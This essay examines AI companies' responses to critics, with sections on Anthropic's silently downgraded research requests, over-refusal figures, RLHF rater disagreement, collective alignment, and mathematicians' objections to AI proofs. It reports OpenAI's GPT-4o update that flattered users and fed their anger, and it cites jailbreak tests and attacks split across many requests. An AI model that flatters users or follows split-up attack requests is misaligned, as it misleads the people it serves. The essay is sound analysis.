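Fable 5 blocked almost all biology, yet it refused fewer than one harmless prompt in 200 in Anthropic's test. Anthropic ran the test with the switch to Opus 4.8 turned on, so an answer from Opus 4.8 probably counted as an answer. The prompts also covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and ordinary biology may have been a small part of them. Someone who wanted Fable 5 and got the older model would have scored the test differently. When Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18 percent with Opus 4.8 filling in and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure, so the safeguards must have stopped more than a third of the questions.

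### The hidden limits

Critics worried that the hidden limits would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model, according to Understanding AI. If Fable 5 produced poor code for training a language model, a tester would not know whether the model was bad at the task or the limits had weakened its answer. Ordinary users could not tell either, and would probably have blamed their own instructions.

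*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds the practical objection that users can report a mistaken block only if they see it. Such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. The essayist's friends in AI safety research could not work out whether their own projects would trigger the limit, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all, even for the kind of work Anthropic wants more of.

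Anthropic had a reason for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard to see what sets it off, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, which would let the company release the model quickly with few false positives. The essayist takes this argument seriously but asks a question the apology does not answer: if hiding works better, why did Anthropic not also hide its blocks on biology and cybersecurity, where the danger seems greater?

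Anthropic changed the rule as the critics had asked, but warned that users might now see more false positives. One researcher soon reported being downgraded to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the researcher would not have known about the switch without the notice.

Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available language models, considers early false positives an acceptable tradeoff ("that's life"). In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he writes that the concealment damaged his trust in Anthropic more than a plain restriction would have. In a note added to his first post on the affair, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* on Interconnects, he credits the company with a quick change but says that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

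Visible switching left a problem for evaluators too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. The original design would have prevented them from finding out at all.

### Who may do AI research

Some critics would have objected even if Anthropic had announced the limits on the first page. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that Anthropic had its safety reasoning backwards. He said that if the aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development, the company with the best model should promise not to use it for that purpose and let everyone else have it. Otherwise, he argued, the leader pulls further ahead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an effort at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, thought that concentrating such abilities in a few companies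 would slow science down.

In its system card, Anthropic says its safety concern is accelerating other developers whose models pose similar risks and who may not have comparable safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this danger is. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when the company made the limits visible, it also justified keeping them by citing its terms of service, which forbid using its models to build competing ones. It cited national security too, including a wish not to help foreign adversaries get more out of their chips.

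These reasons apply better to a rival company or a Chinese chip designer than to an American university. Lambert proposed that academics and non-profit researchers should get access without the safeguards, much as vetted biologists now do. In its replies to the AI researchers, Anthropic offered nothing similar and did not address Howard's argument about the leading company. Willison welcomed the new notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

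*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another essay on LessWrong, calls the concealment a serious mistake but says it is legitimate for Anthropic not to want others to build frontier models with Fable 5, even if the motive is partly competitive. Companies usually choose whether to help their competitors. The problem is that Anthropic called this restriction a safeguard, when it benefits either way and outsiders cannot tell how much of the restriction is caution and how much is business. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior".

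This dispute is partly about facts, such as how much Fable 5 would speed up a competitor. But Howard and Anthropic could agree on those facts and still disagree about whether a private company should be the one to act on them.

### Did Anthropic think its critics were uninformed?

Anthropic did not tell the objectors in any of these replies that they had misunderstood. It conceded that the hidden limits were wrong and that many of the blocked requests were harmless. It came closest to the deficit model when it said that the AI development limits "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work", which suggests that people were overestimating how much work the limits affect. That may well be true, and it would be useful to a worried programmer, but it is irrelevant to Howard's objection.

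Anthropic also wrote several times that false positives would be "frustrating". The word suits someone asking about protein, but it suits less well a researcher who thinks the company made a decision that wasn't its to make, because a better product can relieve frustration but not that objection.

The deficit model would have been hard to apply here. The critics included people who build language models, and the protest began because some of them had read the system card closely. A shorter, vaguer card would have drawn less protest. OpenAI, by contrast, had suggested that some of GPT-4o's defenders misjudged their own well-being, and had sent their emotional conversations to other models on that basis.

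### What people make of a refusal

Experiments suggest that explaining a refusal helps, though perhaps less than giving a partial answer. In 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues compared several styles of refusal. People found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and least appropriate, and they generally liked replies that steered them towards something the model could do. In 2025, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The style of the reply strongly affected people's reactions, but the user's actual motive for asking made almost no difference. Giving general information without the actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

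In 2025, Stefan Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and pick the better one. Users preferred a refusal on ethical grounds only about a quarter as often as an ordinary answer, though they were more forgiving when the request was plainly sensitive, such as one about something illegal. Pasch also found that AI models acting as judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than people did, which is a reason for caution about any over-refusal test judged by a model.

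These studies would have given Anthropic poor guidance on the hidden limits. An answer weakened without disclosure is a kind of partial help, and people who did not know it had been weakened might have rated it quite highly. Learning how the answers were produced angered Fable 5's users, and a rating of the answer alone cannot capture that. The studies also do not show whether an explanation convinces people that a refusal was right or only makes it less unpleasant.

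### What users cannot see

The best defence of Anthropic starts from a real gap in its users' knowledge, since each user sees one conversation while the company sees all of them. A question that is harmless alone may be one of hundreds that together make up an attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question, and the model had to consider them together to recognise their purpose. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. This policy also has a drawback, as ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, would not let its secret questions be stored this way.

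The stakes are also unequal. Ten thousand people who get a somewhat weaker answer lose some time, while one biological attack could kill far more than ten thousand people. Anthropic has some evidence that the danger is real. In an exercise on protecting rice from an engineered disease, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Six teams is a very small sample, and the task was beneficial, but if the model can substitute for scarce expertise there, it may also do so for someone with worse intentions. Someone can accept all this and still think the June margin was too wide.

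Anthropic cannot safely publish all of its reasons. A precise account of what the classifiers look for, or a detailed description of the attacks the company fears most, would help the people the classifiers are meant to stop. Users therefore have to take some of the reasons on trust. This risk justifies keeping the exact criteria secret, but not hiding from users that they have triggered the classifiers. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had promised to tell users when this happens, while still withholding the details.

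Outsiders can check some things about the safeguards that users cannot. Government testers in the United States and Britain examined Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards to see whether an attacker could get past them, and Anthropic reports that the American testers found them extraordinarily strong. Nobody assigned an independent body to count the harmless requests that the safeguards blocked, so most of what is known about those comes from Anthropic or from companies that were trying to measure something else.

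## Preference training: when disagreement between raters is treated as error

Users who objected to the retirement of GPT-4o or the blocks on Fable 5 could complain in public, and the companies answered them. Raters, the people whose judgments developers use to train or test a model, usually click on the answer they prefer. When two raters choose different answers, the developer seldom asks why. Software combines their clicks into one score, and the usual method treats differences in what raters want as mistakes.

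### From clicks to a trained model

Preference training adjusts a model to produce the outputs that raters or users prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which typically has four steps.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. Raters pick the answer they prefer, or give each one a mark.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a single score.
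4. The developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those the raters saw.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

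P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother. Answer A advises against it, while answer B sets out both sides and leaves the decision to the user. Sixty percent of raters firmly prefer A, and 40 percent firmly prefer B. The scores fit these choices best when the formula gives A a 60 percent chance of being preferred, which requires A's score to exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

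Now suppose every rater thinks A is better, but a confusing screen makes each of them click the wrong answer 40 percent of the time. The clicks again split 60 to 40, and the gap is still 0.405. The reward model receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot distinguish raters who disagree from raters who agree but often misclick.

The final step exaggerates the split. With the usual penalty, the ideal trained model multiplies its original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(gap/weight), where the weight is the penalty's strength. If the model was initially equally likely to give either answer and the weight is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 98 percent of the time.

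| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Model gives A (penalty weight 1) | Model gives A (penalty weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 70% | 99.98% |

These figures apply to a simplified case in which only two answers are possible, the scores fit the raters' choices exactly and training reaches its ideal result. Real models can write many different answers, and developers often combine several reward signals, so the figure in practice is unlikely to be exactly 98 percent. The table also shows that the exaggeration depends on the penalty weight. At a weight of 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split.

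Whether 98 percent is a bad result depends on why the raters split. If some of them made mistakes, A is the better answer and the model should nearly always give it. If they firmly disagree, 40 percent of people will nearly always get the answer they like less. That is still defensible when one answer has to serve everyone, because always giving A pleases 60 percent of people, while mixing the answers 60 to 40 pleases only 52 percent. But a chatbot can ask the user whether they want advice or a list of considerations, and then almost everyone can get what they prefer.

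Asking the same raters again would do more to explain the 60 percent than hiring more raters, which would only measure it more precisely. Raters with firm preferences would repeat their choices, while raters who chose wrongly at random 40 percent of the time would match their earlier choices only about half the time.

This procedure resembles the deficit model in form, because a dissenting choice has the same effect on the scores as a mistake. But an engineer who respects every rater's opinion may still use the formula because training needs a single number, so its use does not prove that engineers think raters are ignorant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Unlike the deficit model, the procedure also involves no attempt to inform the dissenters, who are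 simply outvoted.

### Hidden differences between raters

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the ratings but that the reward model has no information about. It can be the rater's identity, mood or income, or which instructions the rater received.

Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, and poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

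Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 percent gain 20 points. Mentioning it would benefit users by 3.2 points on average, but four out of five raters would vote against it. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, with a weight of 0.1, the trained chatbot would be about a million times as likely to leave out the grant as to mention it.

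Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering all pairs of answers equally, the learned scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. It measures how often people prefer an answer, but largely doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. Raters who understand the rule also have a reason to lie, because they can help a favourite answer by voting against its strongest rival.

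Another of their theorems supports ordinary practice when the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The scores then rank the answers by average benefit, so treating disagreement as noise is harmless. But no method that uses only which answer won each comparison can recover the average benefit in every case. For example, the clicks don't contain the missing information about the poorer students.

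Counting intensity would help those students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it could also give great influence to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

### What raters disagree about

Dataset developers have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this in the 2010s. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), they argued that disagreement often comes from ambiguity in the item rather than from rater error. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski later studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Random mistakes should average out, so this was evidence that the disagreement had another cause.

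Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, did similar work on chatbot answers. They obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Raters had clearly conflicting preferences on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it would have used data that overstated how much the raters agreed.

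The researchers then read samples of the conflicting cases and classified the causes. A case could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
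| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

More instruction would not resolve most of these disagreements. A rater who prefers a 50-word answer about gold and silver necklaces has not misunderstood the 350-word one. Still, errors played a part in roughly one case in seven in MultiPref and one in four in HelpSteer2, so the deficit model could explain some of the disagreement. These figures are rough, because when three of the authors labelled 50 new cases from each dataset to check the categories, they agreed with each other only moderately.

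Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect these conflicts. One model, trained to predict marks from 1 to 5, separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed. Where raters had strong but opposite preferences, the average gap was still 1.34. The scores therefore reflected some of the disagreement, but a chatbot trained on them would still learn to take one side firmly.

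Better-qualified raters do not necessarily agree more. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed about chatbot answers because they followed different clinical philosophies. Averaging two such experts' ratings can produce a standard that neither would use with a patient. The paper also describes DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which raters' demographics predicted much of the disagreement.

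The remedy for disagreement between raters depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports problems that practitioners described to researchers. When raters had not followed the instructions, the practitioners retrained them, gave them feedback or dropped them. Sometimes the instructions were too vague and needed rewriting. Sometimes the item contained too little information for anyone to judge, so retraining the rater would have been useless. The practitioners also described subjective tasks, where the answer depends on the rater's own values, feelings or beliefs.

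Not every rating is a considered opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings express no real preference. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. A rater comparing two polite greetings, or scoring a paragraph's political neutrality, may likewise answer only because the task requires it.

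Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been harmless noise, removing those raters should have changed the results much less. However, inconsistent raters may also hold different views from the others, so a developer who drops them could be dropping those views too.

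Consistency checks also miss some problems. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Each can be consistent, and the solution is to ask a clearer question. According to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), it is hard to tell differing opinions from low confidence or careless work. The study tracked raters' mouse movements to see what they read. In its data, reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement, which is evidence against blaming disagreement on skimming.

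### When the raters are wrong

Software provides the clearest cases of raters who lack knowledge, because whether code contains a bug doesn't depend on the rater's values. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested the contractors whom OpenAI paid to rate ChatGPT's answers. Some contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Others reviewed the code, and could run it and look things up. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

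The contractors caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons: the contractors made fewer comments, sometimes did not know the relevant software library, and faced some bugs that were hard to spot. They declined only 4 percent of the tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English, so they seldom used this option to admit that a task was beyond them.

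The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view. The reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of these cases. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critic's help found such a problem in 6 percent of cases.

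The deficit model works as it should here, since people changed their judgment after the critic model supplied a missing fact. The comparison exaggerates the effect, though, because the 24 percent comes only from answers that the critic had already flagged. Reviewers may also have believed some false criticisms, since McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes invented bugs. Contractors working with the critic invented fewer bugs than it did alone.

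In these cases, the problem was too little disagreement. If two raters miss the same bug, they agree, and the data look clean. A developer who keeps only the examples on which raters agree also keeps the raters' shared mistakes.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI made a related mistake with a whole model in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

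OpenAI's automated tests before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

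The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its own responsibility, rather than concluding that users do not know what is good for them. That seems right, because the users who liked the update were not necessarily mistaken. Someone can enjoy one flattering reply without wanting a chatbot that flatters them every day, and a thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. The question of whether liking a model shows that it is good for people came up again in the later campaign to keep GPT-4o.

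OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch based on testers' judgment, even when the numbers look good. This gives dissenting testers more influence, but the April case alone is not enough to determine how much they should have, because testers probably also feel uneasy about some updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI did not publish how often that happens. A reward model may also learn flattery without any new button. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, warn that these models can pick up sycophancy from large, noisy and mixed collections of ratings.

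### Asking the public about the rules

Some developers have tried to learn directly from disagreement. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a project that gathered public views through Polis, an online discussion platform, turned them into a written "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. Participants helped write the principles before training began, rather than rating finished answers.

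OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) takes a different approach. It compares public opinion with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. A third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

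Participants agreed with that model about 80 percent of the time, especially on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views, because the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preference data and may have favored what people like where the written rule was vague.

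OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise how OpenAI responded to the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party or politician, so long as the content does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to specific audiences, but OpenAI declined, citing the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI accepted in principle but postponed until it had better safeguards.

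OpenAI was cautious because participants had judged one prompt at a time without considering wider effects such as mass persuasion. This reasoning resembles the deficit model, but it described the study accurately, since participants had not been asked to weigh those effects. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked them again. It didn't, nor did it check its final proposals with them, so nobody knows whether the explanation would have changed their minds. Even an informed majority might not settle the matter, because the people harmed would be those who received the tailored messages.

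OpenAI later changed its decision on erotica twice. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow it for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). OpenAI abandoned the plan in March 2026 after investors and staff raised safety concerns, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). The participants had been consulted, but they had no veto like the one Swedish towns held over nuclear waste.

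### Keeping the disagreement in the data

In its 2025 study, OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with each other for later work. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examined those disagreements in *CoVal*, using data from the same participants. Participants had ranked answers and rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and they could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. A reward model would have received only the resulting rankings, without either reason.

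Scores based on the criteria put about 75 percent of pairs of new answers in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking, but matched an individual rater's choices only a little over 60 percent of the time. Some of that difference is noise, but a single score also cannot match raters who want opposite things.

The method has drawbacks. Participants must do more than click on an answer, and language models filter out the criteria they classify as too vague or contradictory. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views. A model trained to satisfy the criteria might also learn to write long answers that address every criterion.

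In another approach, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, with a wide range indicating conflict. The training data combined some raters' judgments of helpfulness with others' judgments of harmlessness, without labelling which was which. The researchers tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time. The best new model did so 13.4 percent of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. It recognised helpful answers with 66.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

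When the researchers used the new model without judging answers by their lowest plausible score, it preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Recording the disagreement did not help until someone decided how to use it. Using the lowest plausible score makes sense when raters object that an answer is dangerous. In a dispute about taste, it would let a small group that hates an answer block it for everyone else.

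Developers can also model individuals or groups separately, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews methods for doing this. This could have kept the Pell Grant information for the students who needed it. But it requires more ratings. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and dividing them into ten equal groups raises it to about 10 points for each group. The developer also has to collect personal data, choose which groups to model and work out which one a new user belongs to. A student might reasonably object to a chatbot guessing her family's income.

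Separate models would also learn each group's mistakes. Programmers who miss a certain kind of bug would get more code containing it, and users who reward flattery would get more flattery.

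## Expert critics: objections that cannot be put down to ignorance

Unlike raters, who seldom get to explain their choices, experts who object to an AI company publish their reasons. Some of these experts know more about the disputed subject than most of the company's staff, so they are a good test of the deficit model. If objections came from ignorance, these critics would have few objections, or would drop them once the company explained itself.

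### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed it.

The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a mathematician who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Students developed their skills on problems their supervisors had chosen for the purpose. If a model produces the proofs directly,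 much of this work may never happen, and mathematics could fill with true statements that nobody understands.

Suppose a model writes a correct 400-page proof that no one can follow. An engineer who needed to know whether the theorem was true would be satisfied, but a mathematician who hoped to learn why it is true would gain very little. They would disagree about the proof's worth because they value different things.

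The medallists also complained that companies rush to announce results and fail to credit earlier work. That complaint is partly factual. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published related results with an Anthropic researcher the day before OpenAI's announcement. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool on unpublished drafts, and suspected that the company's model had benefited from them. OpenAI denied this, but *数学在被毁灭？* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, reports that the company admitted it could not completely rule out indirect influence from user data through training.

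### Did the medallists misunderstand AI?

A defender of the deficit model could not easily claim that Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, knows mathematics but not AI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. In September Tao wrote that companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". His worry grew after long use of the technology, so a lack of familiarity cannot explain it, though one person's change of mind in an extraordinary year does not show that experience with AI generally makes people more worried.

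Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, is just as well informed and declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, while others work on problems mainly to gain understanding. He thinks mathematics has needed both, and he did not want to tell a large share of the profession that its temperament was wrong. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models but no payment from the company. He runs a group in Cambridge that tries to make computers prove theorems the way people do, and the success of language models has removed one of the group's main reasons to exist.

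Tao and Gowers know much the same facts about AI and mathematics. More information would probably not make them agree on what mathematics is for, although both think the subject is in trouble.

Part of the argument could still depend on evidence that nobody has had these models long enough to gather. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that useful answers can't be separated from understanding, because people who lack the understanding can't work out which question they need answered. If he is right, the engineer with the 400-page proof will eventually suffer too. But if future models can explain their proofs well and help people choose questions, there will be less reason to worry.

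### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI responded to the declaration by asking several mathematicians to form an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). It has nine unpaid members and no power over any company's decisions. One member, who signed the declaration, describes how the group works in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). Gowers also joined, so people on both sides of the argument about signing advise OpenAI together.

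When OpenAI published *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* on 21 September, its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and this progress had surprised the company's own mathematicians. According to the document, they had therefore discussed how best "to inform the community of the rapid progress" so that the field could prepare and adapt. This resembles the deficit model, because it treats the problem as a lack of information among mathematicians outside the company. They did lack information, though, because OpenAI had not published its results.

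AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release such results and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use, then made its recommendations on releasing results. "A clear plurality" of respondents supported those recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer, so it is unclear how many mathematicians agree with them.

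A week later OpenAI released a large collection of new results. The table compares the medallists' and AGMAI's earlier requests and complaints with what the company announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| Request or complaint | OpenAI's response on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Said it was important to continue |
| Write results up properly and cite earlier work | Set up procedures for revisions and citations, and promised better papers in future |
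| Verify the arguments | Published computer-checkable versions of many proofs |
| Protect human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| Other scientists cannot use the models | Said it was working to release the model responsibly |

OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, figures on how many problems it had attempted and an estimate of the computing power it had used. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

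The company therefore conceded a good deal about how it presents results, but nothing about whether to produce them. It wrote that it had to "continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics and other sciences" to build better tools for scientists. It did not question the mathematicians' facts or competence in that reply, but it counted the results as progress for mathematics, which was the point in dispute.

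This was downstream involvement, like the "GM Nation?" debate, because OpenAI already had the results when it asked how to release them. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that mathematicians launched in September, made this complaint the next day in its *Statements* (2026), writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It called releasing more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

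On 16 October, Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported OpenAI's next step, a gift to the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics. The money may do good and help with the shortage of people to study AI proofs, but it does not give mathematicians any say in what the company does next.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's conduct shows more about its position than any formal reply to the medallists. On 20 November one of its mathematicians announced an AI-generated, computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same association objected to "a new value system" that ranks technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding (AHM, 2026).

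The association added that no mathematician could be fully certain that the proof was correct. This is the weakest part of its objection. A proof checker tests every step, and people can read the short formal statement of the theorem to check that it expresses the right claim. Very few long proofs by humans have been checked as thoroughly. Here the critics do seem to underrate the technology, and explaining how proof checkers work might help. It would not answer the rest of the objection, because a proof can be known to be correct without teaching anyone anything.

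The most direct answer to the medallists from anyone at Google DeepMind came from the researcher Timothy Nguyen, who posted it in a personal capacity. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reprints it. Nguyen concedes the medallists' main premise, that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over thousands of pages and several decades and is more than any one person can fully absorb. In his view, AI proofs would be the next step, and interpreting them might force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

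That is a serious argument about values. But Nguyen also predicts that the objections "will not age well" and warns against nostalgia for "our unassisted minds". Both remarks attribute the objections to the objectors' state of mind. Nguyen's comparison with satellite navigation also has a problem, because GPS gives sailors the position they wanted to know, while the medallists deny that the answer was what they wanted.

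Others have questioned the mathematicians' motives. Stanislav Smirnov, one of the signatories, told 中国新闻周刊 that two friends had compared the complaints to those of diggers replaced by excavators. Smirnov replied that the right comparison was an archaeological dig, where an excavator is faster but may destroy what slower workers would have preserved.

The friends had a point, because people who have won the top prize for solving hard problems stand to lose prestige if machines can solve them easily. But self-interest is a different explanation from ignorance, and it also applies to the companies, which use famous problems to advertise their models. Nor does it settle whether the objection is right. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, directed the criticism at the profession. Universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers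 they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them.

### Critics of the companies' safety

Safety objections to Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly about whether the companies can be trusted. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if the danger became too great. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

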